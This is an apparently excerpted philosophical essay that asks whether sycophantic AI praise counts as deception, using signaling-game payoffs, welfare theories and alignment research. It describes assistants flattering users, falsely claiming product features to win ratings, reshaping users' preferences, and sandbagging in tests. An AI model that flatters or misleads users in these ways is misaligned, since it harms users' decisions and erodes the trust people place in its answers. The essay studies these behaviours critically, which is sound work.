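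The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. The machine would give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. Hedonists can reply that people may refuse because they distrust the machine or are attached to the lives they have.

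In desire theories, welfare is getting what one wants. The desire must actually be fulfilled, so a person who wants a faithful spouse and has an unfaithful one is worse off even if they never find out. The restaurant owner wanted a business that would last, so praise that led to its failure was bad for them, however much they enjoyed it. This is close to the view that counts stated preferences, except that the relevant desire is about the restaurant rather than the answer being rated. Many desire theorists also set aside desires that rest on mistakes and count what the person would want if informed.

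On an objective-list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) mentions health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. The restaurant's failure reduced its owner's security. The praise arguably also reduced their autonomy, because they made a major decision while misinformed about it. But praise may support a person's sense of self-worth, which is also on the list, and the list doesn't include weights for comparing these goods.

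### How much comfort is worth

One way to handle this is to count the comfort of praise separately and ask how much it would have to matter. Let the payoff be welfare plus w times approval:

u(state, message, act) = welfare(state, act) + w × approval(message)

Here w is an exchange rate, the number of welfare points that one point of approval is worth. A user who launches a flawed plan after praise gets 0 + 9w. Criticism would have brought 7 + 4w. Praise is better for the user only if

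9w > 7 + 4w

5w > 7

w > 1.4

This is equivalent to the earlier threshold of 7/12, because a weight of 7/12 on approval leaves 5/12 for welfare, a ratio of 1.4.

An exchange rate of 1.4 is high, because it would make the difference between hearing praise and hearing criticism worth as much as the difference between a failed restaurant and a revised plan. But the threshold is the welfare lost divided by the approval gained, so it falls when less welfare is at stake. If the flaw were a dull name for the restaurant and lowered welfare by 1 point instead of 7, praise would be better at any w above 0.2.

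The threshold also changes if every assistant flatters, because users then ignore the praise and revise all their plans. The table lists this case alongside the two earlier ones, with a total for w = 1.

| Assistants | Average welfare | Average approval | Total at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 8.5 | 6.5 | 15 |
| Half honest, half flatterers | 6.75 | 7.75 | 14.5 |
| All flatterers | 6.5 | 9 | 15.5 |

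At this exchange rate, a flatterer in the mixed population harms the owner of a flawed plan, but users as a group do best when every assistant flatters. Universal flattery is better for them than universal honesty at any w above 0.8, because nobody acts on praise that everyone receives. Only owners of sound plans lose welfare, because they revise their plans needlessly and get 6 instead of 10.

Those owners are worse off, but the praise hasn't changed the probabilities they assign, so it isn't deception under either payoff. Useless answers can harm people's interests too. The high total for universal flattery also depends on users continuing to enjoy praise they know is empty, which is doubtful.

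### A falsehood that affects no decision

The case for a comforting but false answer is strongest when nothing depends on what the user believes. Suppose someone who gave up chess years ago shows an assistant an old game and asks whether the queen sacrifice that won it was sound. It wasn't, because the opponent had a simple defence but missed it. The assistant calls the sacrifice brilliant, and the user is delighted.

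The user will do the same things whether they hear praise or the truth, so their welfare, measured by the outcomes of their acts, is the same too. If that welfare is 5 and w is the weight on comfort, the user's payoff is 5 + 9w with praise and 5 + 4w with the truth. Praise is better if w is above 0, and the two are equal if w is 0. The harm clause isn't met in either case, so the praise isn't deception, even though it has misled the user and earned the assistant a high rating.

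A hedonist can accept this verdict. A desire theorist would want to know why the user asked. If the user wanted the truth about their game, the praise has left that desire unmet, and they are worse off without noticing. On an objective-list theory, the answer depends on whether the list includes knowledge, as some versions do.

Setting the payoff at 5 therefore assumes that beliefs matter only through what people do, so it isn't neutral between the theories. To count the loss of truth itself, the payoff would need a term for the accuracy of the user's beliefs. Caplin and Leahy's models of anticipation also include a term for beliefs, but it rewards pleasant expectations rather than accuracy. With an accuracy term, every misleading answer would do some harm, though in the chess case the harm might be so small that a little comfort outweighed it.

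A belief rarely has this little effect on a person's decisions. The user might enter a tournament because of the praise, or trust the assistant's next opinion too much. An assistant usually can't tell which of a user's beliefs will matter later, which is a good reason for it to tell the truth about the game. But a risk of harm is not itself harm, so if no decision ever depends on the belief, the harm clause still isn't satisfied.

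### Preferences and interests as aims for AI

Researchers on AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the right aims, face a similar choice. Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Revealed preferences are those a person shows through their behaviour. Interests are "what is best for me, objectively speaking".

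He gives three reasons for not relying on revealed preferences. People prefer things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction or a tendency to discount the future heavily. They also have preferences, some malicious, about other people's lives. Finally, preferences adapt to circumstances, so people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they could have.

The first reason applies to the restaurant owner, who launches the plan without knowing about its flaw. The third suggests a subtler problem with ratings, since a writer who has never received useful feedback might be satisfied with empty compliments and rate them highly.

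An AI system aligned with people's interests would not help them harm themselves, and Gabriel thinks it would be less likely to harm others. He treats avoiding damage to human interests as a rough boundary on acceptable AI, alongside safety. But he doesn't think interests are enough as an aim. Theft may be in someone's interest even though they have no right to steal, and appealing to interests doesn't settle whose should come first when they conflict.

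These objections concern what an AI system should do, so they have less force against using welfare as the payoff in a signaling game, where it only measures how the receiver fared. A court can award damages for an injury without ordering anyone to maximise the victim's health. Likewise, someone can use welfare to judge whether an answer did harm without asking the assistant to manage the user's life.

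*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment, partly because a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or expressing their real values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences fail to capture much of what people value. They propose aligning an assistant with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people affected.

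*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues for values over preferences because preferences reflect a person's current understanding of their options. It criticises Gabriel's account of values as too vague to put into practice, and defines values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding merely instrumental ones. A researcher using this definition could ask the restaurant owner what they were looking for when they gave the praise a 9. If the owner says honesty, the praise failed by the owner's own criterion.

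This literature only partly supports the interests view. It gives strong reasons not to treat ratings or clicks as decisive, but much of it recommends replacing them with values or social standards, which are not the same as a person's welfare.

### Disputed, hard to measure and open to abuse

Critics of the interests view can point out that philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Gabriel replies that the disagreement is fairly narrow, because most people accept that a good life has certain core elements. That reply holds for the restaurant case, since all three kinds of theory would normally count the loss of someone's savings as bad for them, but not for the chess game, where the theories disagree about whether anything bad happened.

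Biologists also have some trouble measuring payoffs. Birch notes that a sender that makes a sacrifice for others may lose classical fitness, which counts its own survival and offspring, while gaining inclusive fitness, which also counts its effects on relatives. The choice of measure can determine whether a signal meets the condition that the sender benefits, and it is difficult to calculate inclusive fitness in signaling games without counting anything twice. Biologists still use fitness, but their dispute is mostly about how to measure it, whereas hedonists and their critics disagree about what counts as a benefit.

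Measuring interests is a more practical problem. A user can rate an answer in seconds, while a restaurant may take a year to fail, and may fail because of a recession rather than the flaw in the plan. Gabriel concedes that nobody can observe interests directly, though researchers can collect data on what people think contributes to their well-being and on what makes lives go well. He also notes that preferences are hard to infer from behaviour, because many sets of goals would explain the same choices.

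Another reply comes from the research on orchids. Gaskett and colleagues report that, before their study, biologists had considered the effect of the deception on pollinators negligible. They found the wasted sperm because they looked for it. Studies that follow users after they act on an answer could likewise reveal harm from flattery. Until researchers run such studies, high ratings are poor evidence that flattery does no harm.

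The third objection is that whoever fills in the welfare table has the power to decide what counts as harm. A company could decide that long conversations are good for lonely users, and conclude that the flattery that prolongs those conversations harms nobody. If ratings set the payoffs, users would at least supply the numbers themselves.

In the plan game, the interests view can meet this objection by using the owner's own aim, which was for the restaurant to survive. For harder cases, Gabriel argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. He suggests that such principles could let people direct an AI system within objective limits. A company could not then define welfare entirely by itself.

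Well-meant lies remain a problem even with fair principles. Suppose a health insurer's assistant exaggerates the risk of liver disease to heavy drinkers, who drink less and live longer as a result, which saves the insurer money. If the extra years make the drinkers better off overall, the harm clause isn't met, and the exaggeration doesn't count as deception, however badly it misleads them. A drinker who had asked for the real figures would probably still consider it deception.

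## The case for counting what the receiver would want if informed

A drinker who asked for the real figures has reason to complain about an exaggerated answer even if it helps them live longer, because they wanted to decide for themselves how much risk to take. A middle view defines the payoff as what the receiver would prefer if they knew the relevant facts, including how the answer turned out. This corrects the receiver's factual mistakes while keeping their own aims. When the drinkers learn that the insurer's assistant exaggerated, some may resent it and others may be glad it scared them. On this view, the exaggeration left the resentful drinkers worse off and the grateful ones better off.

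### True preferences and the informed self

The economist John Harsanyi worked out a version of this view in the 1970s. He thought a person's own preferences are the only final test of what is good for that person, but he distinguished two kinds. Manifest preferences are the ones people show in their behaviour, even when they rest on false beliefs or careless reasoning. True preferences are the ones people would have if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a fit state to choose. Harsanyi wanted social policy to satisfy true preferences.

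In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton refined this idea with the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, while clear fluids would help. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his own body and circumstances. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, rather than what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself. The two can differ because someone who knows everything doesn't need a map but can see that a lost traveller does.

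### Rating the praise again

In the plan game, the restaurant owner rated the praise 9 on the day they heard it. Suppose a year later the restaurant has closed, the savings are gone, and the owner knows the assistant would have praised anything. If the owner wanted a restaurant that would last, they would now wish the assistant had criticized the plan, because criticism would have brought them 7 instead of 0. The praise left them worse off by their own informed standard, so it meets the harm clause.

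A second owner wanted to run a restaurant once in their life and didn't much mind whether it lasted. This owner's payoffs are different when the plan is flawed.

| | Launch | Revise |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | 10 | 6 |
| Flawed plan | 8 | 7 |

The second owner would launch even if they knew about the flaw, because launching gives them 8 and the alternative gives them 7. They end up with 8 whether they receive praise or criticism, so the harm clause isn't met and the praise isn't deception.

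The assistant deceived only one of the two owners, although both read the same words, became equally overconfident, gave the same rating and lost the same restaurant. This is possible because many wrongs depend on what the other person wants. For example, someone who walks across two gardens trespasses only in the one whose owner doesn't welcome walkers. The assistant can ask what the owner hopes to get from the restaurant before it comments on the plan.

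A rating given after the event is only a rough guide to an informed preference. The owner may blame the assistant for bad luck, and they can only imagine how the year would have gone if they had revised the plan.

### Feedback after the consequences

Developers can apply the same idea to training by collecting ratings after users have seen the consequences of an answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed a method for doing this. They argue that an immediate rating contains a guess about how well the advice will work, which the advice itself influences. They distinguish two quantities:

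foresight value = the utility the user expects, given their beliefs after the answer

hindsight value = the utility a separate model of the world expects, without having seen the answer

The plan game shows how rating by foresight can encourage flattery even if users take no pleasure in praise. Suppose users rate an answer by the welfare they expect after reading it. Criticism reveals that the plan is flawed, so they expect 7 from revising it. If a fraction f of assistants are flatterers, then

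P(sound | praise) = 1 / (1 + f)

A user who launches after praise therefore expects 10 / (1 + f). When flatterers are rare, this is close to 10, and an assistant facing a flawed plan earns more by praising it than by criticising it. This advantage disappears only when f reaches 3/7 (about 43%), because by then users trust praise less. With hindsight ratings, praise that leads to the launch of a flawed plan earns 0, so the assistant does better by criticising the plan even when flatterers are rare.

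However, hindsight ratings penalise false praise only if users act on it. Once more than 4/7 of assistants flatter, users ignore praise and revise their plans. The owner of a flawed plan then gets a payoff of 7 whether the assistant praises or criticises it, so hindsight ratings give the assistant no reason to prefer criticism.

Waiting a year for each rating would be slow, and letting people suffer real losses to produce training data would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences. They trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise customers in an online shop, people choosing restaurants and students choosing courses. Each case had three options with eight features, and the assistant had a table of facts that the customer could not see. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and supplied the feedback. Each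 setting had 10,000 comparisons for training.

True utility, the measure used to score the result, was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

When the shopping assistant learned from immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed. An assistant trained with hindsight admitted that none of the options had it.

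Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop using pre-written answers from two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each person received a requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant immediately, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could keep or return the product. The regret rate is based on these returns.

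| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings are almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have no reason to prefer the second assistant. The later ratings differ by more than a point. This is good evidence that people can change their minds about an answer after they learn its consequences, at least when the answer concerned a plain fact.

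But the study cannot separate informed preferences from interests, because the researchers told people what to want. Everyone who needed 8K resolution lost by buying a television without it, and nobody was in the position of the second restaurant owner. The improvement also carried over only slightly to a separate test of sycophancy, where the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the version trained with hindsight 0.667 (lower is better).

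### When the truth spoils the comfort

Informed ratings undervalue comfort that depends on a false belief. If the retired chess player learns that the queen sacrifice was unsound, the assistant's praise stops being pleasant, and the player will probably rate it low. That rating doesn't show what the praise was worth to someone who still believed it.

Railton's refinement helps here, because it concerns what the informed player would want for the uninformed one. The informed player might say that an old game doesn't matter and the pleasure was harmless, or might hate being humoured. Both answers are reasonable, but nobody can ask the player which it is without giving away the truth. The best substitute is to ask beforehand, in general terms, whether the player wants to hear about mistakes in old games. The informed view then depends on the kind of general request that the survey of AI users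 collected.

An assistant can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing which true things to say. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, discusses a patient who wants to explore a diagnosis without hearing the odds that a treatment will work. Anthropic wants Claude to find out gently how much the patient wants to know. In another example, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude can say that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared, without claiming that nothing could have been done. The chess player's assistant could also praise the nerve it took to give up the queen, as long as the praise doesn't imply that the move was sound.

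### Facts that nobody has

No one can have full information, and David Sobel and Connie Rosati also argued in the 1990s that the idea may not make sense. To compare two lives properly, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside, but living one can make it impossible to appreciate the other. Someone who could understand all possible lives might be so unlike the original person that their preferences would have little authority.

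The restaurant case needs much less than that. The owner has to know about the savings, the lease and what happened to the business, and learning this wouldn't make them a different person. But someone still has to decide which facts are relevant, and a company could make that choice even if the receiver sets the aims. If the insurer showed drinkers only the number of years they had gained, most might approve of the exaggeration, and fewer might if they also saw how much money it had saved the company.

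Simulated consequences have a related weakness. Liang and colleagues point out that an assistant cannot improve its score by distorting the simulation, because the simulation does not use the answer. That removes one incentive to mislead, but the simulation can still be wrong. Suppose that in the plan game flawed plans succeed in the simulation with probability p, and success is worth 10 and failure 0. Launching then appears to be worth 10p. If the simulation is so optimistic about restaurants that p is above 0.7, praise scores better than criticism, and training rewards flattery again. Liang and colleagues also concede that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect, and a restaurant's success probably depends on such a chain.

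### Flattery that changes what people want

Better information would, in principle, solve those problems, but it doesn't help if flattery changes the preferences themselves. Imagine a writer who shows an assistant a new draft every week. At first the writer wants to improve, and values criticism at 5 and praise at 2. After a week of praise, the writer mainly wants admiration, and values praise at 8 and criticism at 1. A week of criticism restores the original preferences.

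Over ten weeks, the two policies have these totals:

| Policy | By the original preferences | By the changed preferences | By the writer's preferences each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always criticise | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Always praise | 20 | 80 | 74 |

The last column adds up what the writer would report at the time. Praise lowers this total by 3 points in the first week and raises it by 3 points in every later week, so an assistant that maximises it will always praise if there are more than two weeks. The writer need not have any false beliefs by the end. They may know that the assistant praises everything and that their writing has stopped improving, and still prefer the praise.

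Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general model of such cases. Standard models of sequential decisions use one reward function to score every action. Theirs has a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI system's action can change both the state of the world, s, and the person's θ. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is optimal with respect to a particular θ if it maximises the expected value of

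Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where a_t is the action at time t. This sum uses the same θ throughout, even if the person changes along the way. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach. The writer's situation is ambiguous in this sense, because the original preferences favour constant criticism and the changed ones favour constant praise.

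Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. Under Bob's original preferences, each exposure scores −100. Once he believes in conspiracies, he scores it at +100, and a system that maximises his ratings as he gives them will convert him. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can seem welcome if the same mathematics describes a different situation. A music teacher might put a pupil through lessons they dislike until they love the instrument, and the table of rewards could look just like Bob's.

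Always using the original preferences would protect Bob, but it would also prevent changes that people later value. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves Charlie's original preferences may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

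This result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train an assistant on informed preferences over months or years. It matters less for a test of deception, which concerns a single misleading signal. The test can use the informed preferences the receiver had before the signal arrived, for the same reason that it shouldn't rely on a rating the signal has distorted. Otherwise a sender could escape the charge by changing the receiver enough. If praise in the first week misleads the writer about a weak draft, the test counts it as deception, even if the writer later comes to like such praise. By the tenth week, however, earlier flattery has shaped the preferences the writer had before the latest answer, and choosing an earlier baseline requires a judgement about which changes were legitimate.

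### What two developers say they aim for

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of how they want their models to treat users, and neither company makes approval the goal. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a revision of its main document on model behaviour in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

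OpenAI treats faithfulness to the user's intent, rather than literal obedience, as foundational. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model should try to understand what people want and value. When it helps someone compare job offers, for example, it can use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets them correct it. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. For style, however, OpenAI wants answers to follow each user's preferences and counts the user's feedback as evidence of them.

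This is close to an informed-preference payoff that starts from what users say. The user's aims and explicit requests count, and their enjoyment of agreement doesn't show that they wanted it. Under it, an assistant should tell the restaurant owner about the missing lease unless the owner has asked for something other than an assessment. OpenAI also sets some limits that seem to be based more on users' interests. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe guidance from October 2025 under which models should acknowledge the feelings of users with signs of delusions or mania without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. A user in that state might explicitly ask for agreement and still not get it.

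Anthropic gives interests more weight. Under its constitution (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Claude should consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests. It should avoid sycophancy and not encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest. Anthropic also studied excessive praise and validation in conversations where people sought personal guidance, with the stated purpose of protecting users' wellbeing. Career questions made up 26% of those conversations and personal finance 11%, so a question about quitting a job to open a restaurant is plausible.

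But the constitution also contains a test of informed preference, which is that acceptable reliance on Claude is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can supply it unless they have said they want to improve. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and asks it to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. The payoff is then the person's welfare, and their own judgement on reflection is a check on Claude's idea of it. That check is weaker for the writer, because someone who has come to prefer admiration may endorse the praise on reflection.

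These are statements of intent, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow them. The statements may also be least helpful where the payoffs conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example in which a user's request, informed preference and welfare each supported a different answer would reveal more about which payoff OpenAI has in mind.

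Anthropic's rule on honesty doesn't depend on any of these payoffs. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies, such as claiming to love an unwelcome gift. It describes deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". This description depends on whether the person, if informed, would accept being misled, regardless of whether they lost anything by it. The second restaurant owner lost nothing from the false praise, but if they wanted an honest opinion before launching anyway, an attempt to mislead them would still be deception under Anthropic's description.

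## Definitions that leave out harm to the receiver

Several definitions of deception don't require the receiver to lose anything. The restaurant owner who would have launched anyway lost nothing from the false praise but still formed a false impression. If deception doesn't require harm, the assistant deceived this owner too, and we can call a sycophantic answer deceptive without first deciding whether the receiver's payoff represents stated preferences or interests.

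### Two reasons for dropping the harm clause

One of Fallis and Lewis's reasons is the white lie, which deceives someone even if it spares them embarrassment or upsetting news.

Artiga and Paternotte add an example in which nobody knows whether the victim lost anything. Yeroen, a chimpanzee, hurt his hand in a fight with his rival Nikkie and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp made Nikkie leave him alone, Yeroen deceived him, whether or not Nikkie would have gained from attacking.

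A 2011 study by Erat and Gneezy sorts lies by who gains from them. Some help both parties, some help only the liar, some help only the person who hears them, and some hurt both. Praise for a flawed plan helps both parties if the user's payoff is approval, but only the assistant if the payoff is welfare. Under a definition that leaves out harm to the receiver, the praise is deception either way, and the choice of payoff affects only which kind of lie it is.

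Fallis and Lewis give more weight to a different objection, that harm to the receiver doesn't help explain why anyone sends the signal. The sender's gain explains it. Flattery spreads because users rate it more highly than criticism, and it would spread just as fast if launching a flawed plan were worth 8 to every user instead of 0.

The receiver's losses may still explain how much deception can occur before a signaling system stops working. Godfrey-Smith proposed that a use of a signal is deceptive if it would undermine the system by becoming more common. Flattery in the plan game fits this definition, because users ignore praise once more than 4/7 of assistants flatter.

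Fallis and Lewis reply with a version of the mating game in which terrestrial and amphibious females each send the other's usual signal two times in nine. An amphibious female who sends the terrestrial females' usual signal lowers the probability the male assigns to her true type from 1/3 to 2/9, and gets her highest payoff. The male would still go to the beach if every amphibious female did the same, so deception need not undermine itself.

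Godfrey-Smith's proposal also reintroduces the receiver's payoffs, because they determine when a receiver does better by ignoring a signal. If approval were the receiver's only payoff, ignoring praise would never be better than acting on it, and flattery would never count as deceptive.

### A definition for language agents

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adapted a definition that the biologists Searcy and Nowicki had written for animals. It has four conditions:

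- The receiver registers a signal, Y, from the sender.
- The receiver's response benefits the sender.
- The response is appropriate if Y means X.
- X is false.

Kenton and colleagues changed the definition only by letting the signal, Y, include silence. Searcy and Nowicki had left out withheld signals because researchers mostly applied that idea to cooperative animals, and most studies of animal signaling don't expect cooperation. But people do want AI systems to cooperate. The change matters when an assistant praises a user's courage and never mentions the missing lease.

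The definition requires neither intention nor harm, and Kenton and colleagues explicitly accept that it counts white lies as deception. They would rather know whether an AI system's statements are true, even when a false one would help the receiver. They also think an AI system can usually help people without deceiving them.

Definitions that leave out harm to the receiver still require that the sender benefits, because deception and error need different remedies. Errors have many causes, including chance, so developers may never eliminate them. But developers can measure a model's benefit as higher reward in training, and because they control that reward, they may be able to stop rewarding deception.

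In the flawed-plan case, Y is the praise and X is the false claim that the plan is sound. The user responds by giving a rating of 9 and launching. The rating benefits the assistant, and launching is appropriate if the plan is sound. Together, these acts meet every condition, so the praise is deception. The result is less clear if a single act must meet every condition, because launching doesn't benefit the assistant and it isn't obvious what makes a rating appropriate.

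### The definition in a 2025 survey

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of research on deceptive AI, take a similar approach. In their account, a sender emits a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if three things hold:

- The action brings the sender an actual or potential gain.
- The action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, on some model of decision-making that may allow for limited rationality.
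- The receiver's belief does not match the sender's own.

The flatterer's praise can meet all three conditions. The flatterer gains from the user's action if that action includes the rating. The user believes the plan has a 2/3 chance of being sound, which makes launching it rational. The flatterer has observed that the plan is flawed, so the user's belief differs from its own.

The condition about beliefs is harder to apply to a real assistant. An assistant that mistakes a sound plan for a flawed one and praises it anyway meets the condition, even though the user's belief is true, but an assistant that has formed no view of the plan cannot meet it, however badly it misleads the user. Chen and colleagues avoid attributing intentions to AI systems, but they word this condition as if the systems had beliefs. Elsewhere in the survey they refer only to false beliefs, and using that wording here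 would avoid the problem.

They list sycophancy as a form of deception, alongside bluffing and deliberate underperformance in tests. It would be more accurate to say that sycophancy often produces deception, because the conditions for deception apply to particular answers and some sycophantic answers don't meet them. For example, an assistant that echoes a user's taste in music may not give anyone a mistaken belief.

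### Whether the false belief earns the reward

A flatterer that praises every plan might seem indifferent to the truth rather than deceptive. Chen and colleagues discuss this possibility as "bullshit", a term Hicks and colleagues applied to language model output in 2024. According to Chen and colleagues, the receiver's false belief reliably leads to the sender's gain in deception, while any gain from bullshit is incidental.

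By that test, the original plan game is a doubtful case. Users rate praise 9 because it is pleasant, and in the game they would give the same rating even if they didn't believe the praise. The user ends up with a less accurate belief and the assistant gets a high rating, but the belief doesn't cause the rating.

The result is different if the pleasure comes from believing that the plan is sound, because a user who knew about the flaw would then get no pleasure from the praise. If the rating depends on that pleasure, the AI is rewarded because the user holds a false belief.

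Artiga and Paternotte's own definition requires neither harm to the receiver nor benefit to the sender. Instead, a deceptive behaviour or trait must have the function of misinforming someone, and must succeed. A thing's function, in their sense, is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. If training produced flattery because raters believed it, then the flattery's function is to misinform people, but if raters like praise whether or not they believe it, their false beliefs are a side effect.

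Dropping the harm clause leaves a factual question about ratings. This may be easier to answer than what is good for people, because researchers can vary whether raters believe the praise and compare the scores.

### What makes a response appropriate or rational

Kenton and colleagues ask whether the receiver's response is appropriate, and Chen and colleagues ask whether it is rational. Both terms presuppose that the receiver is trying to achieve something. Wilson and Angilletta made this explicit in a similar 2015 definition, which Artiga and Paternotte quote. Instead of Searcy and Nowicki's "appropriate" response, it describes one that "would also benefit the receiver" if the signal were true.

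Definitions that leave out harm therefore still use the receiver's payoffs, but to judge whether a response is appropriate or rational. That depends on the payoff the response would bring, or could be expected to bring, given what the signal conveys, whereas the harm clause concerns the payoff the receiver got in the actual state. The table compares the user's two acts after praise.

| Receiver's payoff | Launch | Revise |
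|---|---|---|
| Welfare, if the plan is sound | 10 | 6 |
| Expected welfare, at a 2/3 chance that it is sound | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Approval, in either case | 9 | 9 |

If the payoff is welfare, launching is both appropriate and rational, and the praise is deception under both definitions as long as the rating counts as part of the response. If the payoff is approval, the result depends on how "appropriate" and "rational" are read. If an act is appropriate whenever no other act is better, launching qualifies, but so do revising and tossing a coin, and the condition excludes nothing. On a stricter reading, a response is appropriate only if the truth of X would give the user a reason for it. Launching does not meet that condition, so the praise is not deception.

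The rating raises the same problem. If a user rates answers to reward good advice, a 9 is appropriate only if the plan is sound, but a user who is reporting enjoyment can appropriately give a 9 even if the praise is misleading about the plan.

Still, these definitions depend much less on the choice of payoff than the harm clause does. With a weight of w on approval and 1 − w on welfare, as before, launching a sound plan beats revising it by

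[9w + 10(1 − w)] − [9w + 6(1 − w)] = 4(1 − w)

This is positive unless w is 1, so launching is appropriate for any user who cares at all about how the plan turns out. But under the harm clause, the praise stops being deception once w reaches 7/12.

The praise also counts as deceiving both restaurant owners, because both would do better to launch a sound plan. They differ only in what a flawed plan is worth to them. The insurer's assistant counts as deceiving its drinkers too. Cutting down would be appropriate if the risk were as high as the assistant claims, but the drinkers are responding to a false figure, even if cutting down helps them live longer.

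Kenton and colleagues have a separate category, manipulation, which could cover flattery that fails the test for deception. Their examples include using compliments or praise to charm someone into doing something. In manipulation, the person's response benefits the AI system and results from pressure, a faulty mental state or a bypassing of rational deliberation. This definition doesn't require harm either, and they concede that it may be too broad, since it could include jokes and stories with plot twists.

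### Separating deception from damage

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines lying, deception and damage separately. A lie is a statement the sender believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words. Deception concerns the receiver's beliefs, and only damage concerns the receiver's payoff. An assistant that praises someone's courage and doesn't mention the lease may deceive them without lying.

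On Sobel's definition, a message m is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message, n, that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. More exactly,

belief after m = p × belief after n + (1 − p) × ρ

Here p is at least 0 and less than 1, the belief after n assigns the true state a positive probability, and ρ is a belief that assigns it zero probability. The belief after m is the belief after n with some error mixed in.

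When the plan is flawed, criticism would make the user certain of the flaw, while praise leaves the user's probability of a flaw at 1/3. The user's belief after praise is therefore a weighted average, with weight 1/3 on the belief that criticism would produce and 2/3 on a false certainty that the plan is sound. The praise is deceptive with p = 1/3, whatever the user gains or loses.

Sobel compares a message with the others the sender could have sent, whereas Fallis and Lewis compare the receiver's beliefs before and after the message. If every assistant flatters, praise leaves the user's probability of a flaw at 1/2, where it started, so it misleads nobody by Fallis and Lewis's test. By Sobel's, the praise is deceptive if criticism would have convinced the user, because the assistant could then have brought them closer to the truth, but not if the user would have ignored any answer.

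This makes the definition broad enough to also count an assistant as deceptive when it declines to assess a flawed plan, if its criticism would have convinced the user. Sobel informally describes deception as deliberate, but his formal definition has no condition about the sender's intentions or gains that would exclude such cases.

Sobel calls a message damaging if another message would have led the receiver to an act with a higher payoff in the actual state. The praise damages the owner who gets 0 instead of 7, but not the one who gets 8 either way. The pleasure of praise doesn't count, because Sobel assumes that the message affects the receiver's payoff only through what the receiver does.

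He then proves that, with two states, deception must harm a receiver who always chooses the best act given their beliefs, if the more accurate message would have led them to choose a different act. This is because when their belief moves closer to the truth, any change in their choice is to an act that is better in the true state. With three or more states, a false belief may happen to lead the receiver to the right act.

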